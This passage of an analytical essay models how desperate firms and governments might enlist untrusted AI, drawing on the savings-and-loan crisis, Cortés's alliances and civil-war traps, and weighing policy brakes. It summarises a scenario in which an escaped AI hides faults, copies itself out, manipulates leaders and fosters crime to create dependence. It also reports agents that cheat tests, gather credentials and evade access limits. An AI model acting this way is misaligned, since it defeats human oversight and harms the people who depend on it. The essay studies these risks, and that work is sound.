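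In the scenario, the deaths at first lead to more caution. The company withdraws the model and raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. According to the scenario, releasing powerful models early can make the public and governments more alert to the danger. But the leading company is pulling further ahead, so this company then starts using its next model internally, even though it can't rule out that the model is hiding its faults.

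Real developers also became more careful after the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and describes tighter controls on the company's research systems. Accidents may therefore raise standards when they are visible, but leave the pressure to cut corners unchanged when they are hidden. Desperate firms have reasons to keep their accidents secret, so others may learn especially little from them.

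### When the AI gains from disorder

A misaligned AI would need computing power, money and access to equipment to pursue its aims. People control nearly all of these, so it would have a reason to look for human allies. The easiest to recruit would be people who were losing to rivals and had no better source of help. The AI would gain if more governments and firms became desperate, and it might try to make that happen.

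In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the US government shuts down Agent-4, an AI that is better than people at research and hacking and has turned against its makers. But Agent-4 has already arranged for copies of itself to escape. It publishes itself online and writes to leaders in several dozen countries. It admits that they have reason not to trust it completely, but says they should trust the United States even less, because America is about to dominate them all. The United States offers these countries access to a safer system. More than a dozen refuse because they would still depend on America, and they begin to use Agent-4 for minor tasks.

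Agent-4 then secretly helps hackers, terrorists and organised criminals. Some governments let it run their cyber defences and police work, and crime falls sharply. As war looks more likely, many also put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles. In effect, Agent-4 creates the threat and then offers protection from it. This could raise all three factors in the loop gain by bringing more actors close to ruin, making the safe options look worse, and offering an untrusted AI as the way out.

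The AI systems in the scenario are themselves close to being desperate actors. Agent-4 and a Chinese system allied with it estimate that they have a 10 per cent chance of taking over the world, but expect American AI to overtake them soon. They push for a war because waiting would leave them with nothing. When the United States responds to an Iranian attack with restraint, they negotiate instead. The American AI agrees to let them have three-quarters of outer space if they leave Earth alone. Dunmore's contest with Calder might also end in a settlement.

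The scenario's author says the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed. Daniel Kokotajlo, also of the AI Futures Project, comments that its events seem to move a bit too fast and end a bit too well.

Disorder could also work against such a system. Wars and crime waves damage power stations, chip factories and data centres, and an AI that people find useful may gain more by keeping things running. People could slowly come to depend on it without a crisis. A system would have a reason to cause disorder mainly if it were short of time, as Agent-4 is, or if people were close to exposing it.

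The AI's aims also only partly explain such an alliance. If an AI escaped from an American company and joined forces with North Korea, it could do so only because North Korea already had enemies it wanted help against. On one view, this makes the problem mostly political. People with conflicting aims usually live together peacefully under common laws, and AI systems might too, so wars break out when institutions fail and not just because aims differ. In a future conflict, both sides might include people and AI systems. But ending every human conflict, so that no AI could find an ally, may be much harder than building AI that doesn't escape.

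So far, the evidence that AI agents cause harm for reasons of their own is weak. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the July attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI found that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. Some also collected credentials and access that might be useful to the other agents, even when these didn't help with their own task. That is a step toward seeking power in general, but the agents showed no sign of trying to make anyone desperate or dependent on them.

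### Cortés and Tlaxcala

In Mexico, a hard-pressed people allied with an outsider and ended up under foreign rule. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) recounts that Hernán Cortés landed there in 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztec empire he meant to conquer had several million people. For the final assault on its capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies.

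Many of those allies came from Tlaxcala, where Cortés had taken shelter after the Aztecs drove him out of the capital. The Aztecs had kept Tlaxcala almost permanently at war and cut it off from trade, so its people had no salt and no cotton for clothes, according to Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala*. The alliance defeated the Aztecs, but the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

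Kokotajlo concludes that an AI takeover could look like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. The group with the advisers wins, but by the end the advisers are in charge. The advisers wouldn't need overwhelming technology. Cortés had steel, horses and a few cannons, but he depended heavily on diplomacy.

The analogy is weaker here because Tlaxcala may not have been desperate. Kokotajlo describes it as a city that was thinking about rebelling, but University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico* describes an independent state that had repelled Aztec domination. Both sides probably found the fighting useful for training young warriors. Tlaxcala's leaders may have seen Cortés as a chance to win a long war rather than as their only escape from ruin.

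Not everyone in Tlaxcala wanted the alliance. Colonial accounts describe the general Xicotencatl the Younger as a traitor, and he later became a Mexican hero for opposing Cortés. Hassig argues in *Xicotencatl* that both reputations owe less to what he did than to how later generations judged the conquest. This makes it hard to know the real motives of the people who decided on the alliance.

Calling Cortés the conqueror also understates what his allies did. In the University of Texas account, the Spanish provided the pretext for a challenge to the Aztecs, but indigenous communities "collectively sealed the fate of the Aztec Empire". Tlaxcala did better than the story of betrayal suggests. According to Ocon's *La República de Los Indios*, Tlaxcala's leaders kept their autonomy in the decades after the conquest, partly by appealing to one colonial authority after another. An ally of a misaligned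 AI might have no such authorities to appeal to.

Smallpox raises another doubt, because it killed people on all sides and threw the region into chaos. After Matthew Barnett and others stressed the importance of disease, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might be possible only in times of disruption. He withdrew this qualification after reading three long histories. Another of his examples, the Portuguese commander Afonso, seized ports around the Indian Ocean without the help of a plague or a civil war. Even if the qualification were true, it would not hurt the analogy much, since the loop already assumes disruption.

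An AI would also depend on the allies hosting it for electricity and chips, whereas Cortés's men could live off the land. Its hosts could cut off these resources if they acted in time, but they couldn't cut off copies running elsewhere. Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. The cases show that a small outsider can gain power by joining one side of a local conflict, but not how often this happens.

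### How large D could be now

For a typical enlistment today, D is probably well below one. A firm whose AI agent works well can take business from its rivals, but the rivals can often buy a similar agent before they fail. The accidents of 2026 affected many organisations, but there were no reports of any organisation failing as a result. There is no sign yet of an AI system that sets out to make others desperate.

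The loop would need a much higher figure to grow through ruin alone. If one accident victim in a hundred failed, it would take about 1,700 victims to ruin the 17 actors needed for one more enlistment. Even at the higher crisis values, it would take more than 400.

A few extreme cases could still raise the average a great deal. Suppose one enlistment in 1,000 gave an AI system control of a payment network, and the system's failure ruined 2,000 businesses that depended on the network. That one case would add 2 to D, even if the other 999 enlistments harmed nobody.

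One capability that would make such cases more common is getting into many organisations before anyone reacts. In the July attack, the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, so they could do more than any of them could have done alone. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. A desperate firm could run such an open-source model without any developer watching.

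Greater skill at ordinary work would also raise D. An agent good enough to run an entire industry's back offices could take most of the business within months, before competitors could copy it. If several firms relied on copies of the same agent, one fault could ruin them all at once, along with clients who had spread their business among them as a precaution.

An AI system would need more than hacking or office skills to gain from disorder. It would have to plan over months, hide its actions from its hosts and persuade leaders to trust it with more power. It would also have to judge which actors were close enough to ruin to accept its help but still had something valuable to give it.

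## What stops the loop, and when it fails to

Ruin spread from one actor to another long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, insolvent American lenders weakened healthy ones by outbidding them for deposits. Countries that have had one civil war are unusually likely to have another, perhaps because the first war leaves them poorer. Both cases give evidence about how ruin spreads and what governments can do about it, but they can't show whether desperate actors would use AI, because neither involves it.

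### Insolvent lenders that stayed open

Savings and loans, or thrifts, took in savings and lent the money to home buyers, mostly at fixed interest rates. When market rates soared around 1980, thrifts had to pay savers more than the old mortgages brought in. The FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the agency that insures US bank deposits, counts 415 insolvent thrifts at the end of 1982, about one in eight. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the final bill was about $160 billion.

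Most of the insolvent thrifts stayed open, and new laws gave them more ways to gamble. Congress raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account, phased out limits on the interest thrifts could pay, and let them lend developers the full appraised value of a project. A thrift with nothing left to lose could now attract large amounts of insured savings by offering a higher rate. Empire Savings and Loan, in Mesquite, Texas, grew from about $13 million in assets to more than $300 million between 1981 and 1983, then failed in March 1984.

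Other lenders had to match these rates or lose their depositors. In Texas, even well-capitalised banks and thrifts paid at least half a percentage point extra. Half a point costs a bank with $1 billion in deposits $5 million a year. If the bank normally earned $8 million, it would lose more than half its profit even if it had made no bad loans. According to the FDIC history, banks also began to copy the thrifts' lax lending practices, because borrowers could use one lender's terms to bargain with another.

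*Dangers of Capital Forbearance* (Kane, 1987) called the insolvent thrifts "zombies" and described an industry split into the living and the living dead. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC* (Kane and Yu, 1994) argued that the zombies squeezed the survivors' profit margins, which made new insolvencies more likely and recoveries rarer. The AI loop has the same kind of feedback, with untrusted AI in place of reckless lending.

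It is unclear how strong the feedback was. Kane and Yu count 685 new insolvencies and 747 recoveries between 1986 and 1989, but the counts don't show how many of the new insolvencies the zombies caused. The Southwest's economy was also declining, which would have ruined many lenders anyway. The FDIC history concludes that the decade's commercial bank crises would have happened even without the thrifts, although the thrifts raised banks' costs and encouraged them to take risks.

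### Why supervisors waited

The thrifts' insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), had $6.3 billion at the end of 1982, about a quarter of what it needed to close the insolvent thrifts. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money on the problem and didn't want to alarm people by closing hundreds of lenders. Many officials also believed the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Rates did fall, and many thrifts were profitable again in 1983, but insolvent ones still held 35 per cent of the industry's assets.

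Supervisors were also poorly placed to act. In 1984 the average thrift examiner earned $24,775, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC, and thrifts often hired away experienced examiners. The officials who were supposed to follow up on examiners' reports worked for regional banks that the thrifts owned. Regulators had also cut capital requirements and loosened the accounting rules, so an insolvent thrift could look sound on paper, and supervisors had to wait until it failed even the looser test.

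Leaving the losses off the books also protected the careers of top officials, which Kane and Yu give as another reason for doing it. Kane thought the insurer was gambling too, by buying time in the hope that growth and luck would rescue the thrifts. In a separate paper, he compared its conduct with that of officials in Ohio and Maryland, whose own insurance schemes for thrifts did not last the decade. He wanted supervisors to threaten weak thrifts with takeover well before they became insolvent, so that owners would put in more money while they still had something to lose.

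Waiting sometimes worked. Kane and Yu cite a study of 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982. By 1987, 68 had recovered, 92 had closed or merged, and 77 were still insolvent. Their own estimates suggest that a delay of up to a year would have paid off about as often as it lost money, before counting the harm to other lenders. Longer delays cost much more. Even when a thrift recovered, its owners kept most of the gains, while the insurer paid for the thrifts that didn't.

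The delay ended with a 1989 law that abolished the insurer and the thrift regulator. It provided public money and set up a new agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, to take over insolvent thrifts. The extra interest these thrifts paid had been rising that year, and it fell quickly once regulators had the money to act. A 1991 law then required supervisors to intervene early. According to the online economics library Econlib, taxpayers had paid $124 billion by the end of 2004, and the government had charged healthy banks and thrifts about another $30 billion. These healthy institutions had already paid higher deposit rates because of the insolvent thrifts.

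### How a few gamblers can be enough

This history seems to contradict Ben-David and colleagues, who found that distressed banks cut their risks and paid depositors slightly less. Part of the difference comes from supervision. The FDIC had the money to close failing savings banks and the will to restrain others, while the thrifts' regulators had neither until 1989.

The rest may come from a reckless minority whose behavior doesn't show up in an average. Kane and Yu cite evidence that many troubled thrifts avoided excessive risks, and in Texas a small number of very fast-growing thrifts accounted for much of the growth. But all lenders compete for the same savers, so a few reckless bidders could raise costs for every lender in the state.

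A low share of gamblers in the AI loop is therefore reassuring only if each gambler does little damage. If one ruined actor in ten gambles and each gamble ruins twenty others, the result is the same as if half gamble and each gamble ruins four. Calder could do this kind of damage by pricing its agent's work below cost. Its bank would bear most of the losses, while every other payroll firm would have to cut its prices or lose clients.

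### Countries that fall back into war

*Breaking the Conflict Trap* (Collier, Elliott and colleagues, 2003) describes a vicious circle in which civil war wrecks a country's economy, which raises the risk of further war. An estimate based on the book's model puts the chance of renewed war at 44 per cent in the first five years of peace. The evidence from Colombia's coffee regions suggests one way this could happen, since people with low wages give up less by joining an armed group. A government that fears another war may also spend money on its army instead of on rebuilding.

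The trap mostly concerns one country falling back into war, while the AI loop spreads from one actor to others. But both raise the question of whether earlier disasters cause later ones or the same weakness causes them all. In some countries, poverty, weak institutions or old grievances last for decades. These could produce one war after another even if no war made the next more likely.

Past civil wars can appear to make new ones more likely even when they have no effect. Suppose that out of 100 countries, 20 are fragile, with a 40 per cent chance of civil war in any five-year period, and 80 are stable, with a 2 per cent chance. Past wars do not change either figure. After five years, about eight of the fragile countries and one or two of the stable ones will have had a war. Over the next five years, those countries face an average risk of about 34 per cent, almost five times the 7 per cent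 average for the rest.

Miguel reports that a fifth of all nations have had at least ten years of civil war since 1960, but both explanations predict this clustering. A better test would compare a country's risk before and after a war, or look at wars that began for reasons unrelated to the country's lasting traits. Rebuilding quickly after a peace deal could break the cycle if war itself causes the next war, but it would leave most of the risk in place if lasting traits do. Similarly, an industry with thin margins and heavy debts might keep producing desperate firms even if no AI agent ever harmed a competitor.

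### Financial support from governments

A brake on the AI loop has to lower at least one term in m = D × g × u, where D is the number of actors each enlistment ruins, g is the share of them that gamble, and u is the share of gambles that rely on untrusted AI. In the crisis example, D was 5, g was 0.6 and u was 0.4, so m was 1.2. Cutting any one of the three terms by just over a sixth would bring m below 1, and the loop would die out.

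Financial support mainly lowers D. If a central bank keeps credit cheap, Dunmore can refinance its debt and survive a price war with Calder. If laid-off workers receive benefits, they keep spending, and fewer shops and restaurants fail. Support also reduces the number of actors that AI progress ruins in the first place.

But support can also keep gamblers in business. If the government guaranteed Calder's loan for another two years, the owners would still have nothing to lose and would have time for several bets instead of one. Suppose a rescue programme cuts D from 5 to 4 but raises g from 0.6 to 0.8, because owners who would have had to close now stay in charge. The loop gain then rises from 1.2 to 1.28. A government can avoid this by supporting workers and healthy competitors, and by rescuing a failing firm only if its owners give up control.

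Cheap credit also can't restore a lost market. The fall in interest rates in 1983 helped many thrifts because high rates had caused their losses. But Calder's clients no longer need it, and a lower interest rate won't bring them back.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas object to relying on support for a different reason. In their model, firms automate too much because each bears only a small share of the lost sales that its layoffs cause. A basic income would give everyone more to spend, but it wouldn't change what a firm saves by automating one more task. It could make the problem worse by attracting more firms to the market, since each would then bear a smaller share of the lost sales. A tax on profits wouldn't help either, because the level of automation that maximizes profit before tax also maximizes it after tax.

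They propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the task costs other firms:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

Here ℓ is the total loss of sales per automated task and N is the number of firms. In the example with seven firms, ℓ is 0.35 of a wage, so the tax is 0.30. Firms then automate 35 per cent of their tasks, the level that earns them the most as a group, instead of 65 per cent. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If more workers found new jobs at good pay, the lost sales would shrink and so would the tax. The tax would become a subsidy if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs than the ones they had lost.

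A practical objection to the tax is that the tax office would have to know how many tasks each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this is difficult but think payroll records, purchase records and audits would make a rough estimate possible. The difficulty is worse for the AI loop than they suggest, because many of the small employers that left Calder would have had no payroll staff to lay off. A tax that counted replaced workers would therefore have missed the departures that ruined Calder.

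### Taking control from failing owners

Insolvency law and loan agreements lower g. Calder's bank would lose money on average from the owners' plan, so it would stop the plan if it could. In the hurricane study, companies that had broken their loan covenants took less risk, which suggests that lenders have this kind of influence.

But a fund that has lent to fifty software companies may prefer to extend its loans rather than report that ten of the companies can't repay, for the same reason that the thrifts' supervisors preferred generous accounting.

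Strict rules can also do damage. Managers who expect to lose their company at the first sign of weakness have more reason to hide trouble, and hidden trouble makes a gamble more likely. Lenders who seize many firms at once and sell them quickly can push down the value of similar firms. Those firms then find it harder to borrow, so rules meant to limit g can raise D.

Lenders also protect their own interests rather than those of bystanders. If the plan would repay the bank more on average than a sale would, the bank might well approve it despite a one in ten chance that 60,000 people would lose a month's wages. Stopping the plan would take someone with a duty to those employees, such as a regulator of payroll firms.

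### Exits for losing leaders

No bank can take over a government, so the equivalent way to stop the loop is an offer that makes losing tolerable. A defeated president might accept safe exile, as Idi Amin did, and a party might accept defeat if it trusted the winner to hold another fair election.

The earlier numerical example gives a sense of how generous the offer would have to be. The desperate actor has a 5 per cent chance of survival without the AI and a 40 per cent chance with it, and expects to lose 0.20 from the harm the AI might cause. Let v be the value of a safe exit, where staying in power is worth 1 and ruin is worth nothing. If the exit stays open even to a leader who enlists the AI and loses, the leader refuses the AI only when

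0.05 + 0.95v > 0.40 + 0.60v − 0.20

which requires v to be above about 0.43. If the offer lapses once the leader enlists the AI, the last v term disappears, and an exit worth about 0.16 is enough. A modest offer with that condition could therefore work better than a generous one without it.

For the condition to work, outsiders would have to find out that the leader had enlisted the AI. The leader would also have to believe that the next government would honour the deal, but a new government has little to lose by breaking it. A host country can offer better protection, at least while its government lasts. Easy exits also weaken the deterrent against starting reckless wars.

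### Refusal by AI providers

AI companies can lower u by refusing risky customers, limiting what an agent may do, or cutting off a user whose agent causes harm. In the crisis example, suppose three-quarters of the gambles that use untrusted AI depend on a commercial provider, and providers refuse half of those. A third of the refused actors find another untrusted system, and the rest give up on AI. Then u falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the loop gain from 1.2 to 0.9.

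The result depends on how many refused actors look elsewhere. If all of them do, u stays at 0.4, and some will run open-weight models that nobody can monitor or switch off. If this raised D from 5 to 6, the loop gain would rise to 1.44. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that blocking one step reduces the risk from that path, but that people should examine alternative routes before claiming that the overall risk has fallen.

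Providers also can't easily tell who is desperate. Calder pays its bills, and its request for a payroll agent looks like anyone else's. If providers refused every firm with weak finances, they would deny a safe service to firms that might have used it to recover, and leave them only careless suppliers to buy from. Cutting off an existing customer without warning could ruin both the customer and the clients who depend on it.

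For these reasons, offering desperate actors something safe may work better than refusing them. In the earlier example, the actor voluntarily switched to a trusted system, even though it was somewhat less capable. But someone has to build and test that system before the crisis, when few customers will pay extra for it.

### Liability and audits

Liability rules make whoever causes harm pay for it, and audit rules require outsiders to check a system or its developer. Both should lower u. They could also lower D, since a victim who receives compensation quickly is less likely to fail.

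Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some US states have pursued their own rules, including Illinois with SB 315. Rules for developers can make models safer, but they do less to limit customers such as Calder, which decide how much power to give an agent.

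Liability works poorly on the users who most need deterring, because a company that fails can't pay. In the numerical example, the desperate actor gains 0.35 in survival by using the AI and faces a 10 per cent chance of a penalty worth 2. If the actor always had to pay, doubling the penalty to 4 would raise the expected penalty to 0.40, and it would decline the AI. But if it pays only when it survives, which has a probability of 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.16, and it goes ahead. The penalty would have to be above 8.75 to stop it.

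Compulsory insurance avoids this problem because the user pays at the start. The expected harm to others in the example is 4.8, far more than survival is worth to the actor, so a premium that covered it would stop the enlistment. An insurer would have to estimate the risk of a system that nobody has tested, and might refuse to cover it. Refusal would also discourage enlistment, provided the authorities could find users who went ahead uninsured.

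Strict rules can push desperate actors toward systems outside the law. Audits make trusted AI slower and more expensive to obtain. If an audited payroll agent will be available in six months and a copied open-weight one is ready tomorrow, an actor with nine months left may choose the copy. An audit can also give false comfort when it covers the developer's tests but not the customer's use.

### Backlash and learning from failures

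The prospect of public anger can lower u before anything goes wrong. Calder's owners would hesitate to give an agent the payroll accounts if they expected clients to leave when they heard about it. After an accident, though, public anger can also ruin firms. If one firm's agent loses a month's wages, clients may abandon every payroll firm that uses AI, including those that tested their systems properly. Some of those firms will fail, which raises D. A careful AI developer could lose its customers along with a careless one, leaving fewer trusted systems on the market.

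Anger may also fail to change policy. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that when governments treat AI as a matter of national advantage, restraint becomes politically harder, even if the technical limits and social harms are large. A government that loses popularity over AI could itself become desperate if its leaders expect prosecution after an election.

Learning is a milder form of this brake. Firms that see a competitor's agent fail may test their own more carefully, which lowers u, and firms that depend on AI suppliers may prepare for a failure, which lowers D. The clearest examples in 2026 came from developers. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, it stopped training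 its most capable models again after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes give up time after a visible failure. But OpenAI could absorb the delay, and a struggling competitor might see a rival's pause as a chance to catch up. A pause also doesn't affect models already in use, which may be all a firm like Calder needs.

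Rohde also suggests that AI can hide failures from the organisation that uses it. Managers see plausible output and think they have replaced their skilled staff, so they stop hiring and training people, and discover what they have lost only when something breaks. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how common this is. It cites a 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers worked 19 per cent more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may be out of date. The mistaken belief is the more relevant finding, because a firm that misjudges its AI in the same way won't know it has anything to learn.

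### When the loop would feed itself

Six conditions would make the loop gain more likely to exceed one. None is enough by itself, because a low value of D, g or u can offset high values of the others. As of October 2026, the two conditions on the third link hold widely. Those on the second and fourth links hold only partly or only for some actors, and there is little sign yet of the condition on the first link.

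- Many actors are hit together (disruption to ruin). If AI ruins firms one at a time, lenders can deal with each, and competitors can absorb its clients. If it ruins hundreds in the same quarter, lenders lose track and buyers disappear. US bankruptcy figures for 2026 show no clear wave that AI caused, although private lenders' slow reporting could hide the start of one.

- Losers have no tolerable exit (ruin to gamble). Most company owners in rich countries do have one, since they can usually close the firm, lose what they invested and start again. The condition holds for some rulers who expect prison or death after a defeat, and perhaps for armed groups that don't trust any peace deal. These actors are few, but they control armies and police forces.

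- Capable untrusted AI is easier to get than trusted AI (gamble to untrusted AI). This holds for most uses that involve real power. Untrusted AI is generally available, while very few systems come with good evidence that they are safe to run a company's accounts or choose military targets without supervision.

- Most of the harm falls on others (gamble to untrusted AI). This also holds widely, because a bankrupt company can't compensate its victims and a fallen leader rarely does. The lawsuits against OpenAI may shift some of the cost of accidents back to developers.

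- Ruin spreads faster than institutions respond (untrusted AI to further disruption). In the crisis example, the first three rounds contain 240, 288 and 346 enlistments. If regulators then halve u, the loop gain falls to 0.6 and the total reaches about 1,390. If they act one round earlier, it stops at about 960. AI agents can break into an organisation within days, while a new law takes months or years, so institutions could easily be too slow. But the rapid break-ins of 2026 are not known to have ruined anyone, so there is no evidence that ruin itself is spreading at that speed. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that AI capabilities can grow faster than controls without making the controls inadequate, if they had a large enough margin to begin with.

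- Failures are hidden or blamed on rivals (untrusted AI to further disruption). This holds in part. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins, but smaller firms attract less scrutiny and might not. In a conflict, a government whose own AI system had failed might blame an enemy attack, and the enemy would then have to prepare for retaliation over something it hadn't done.
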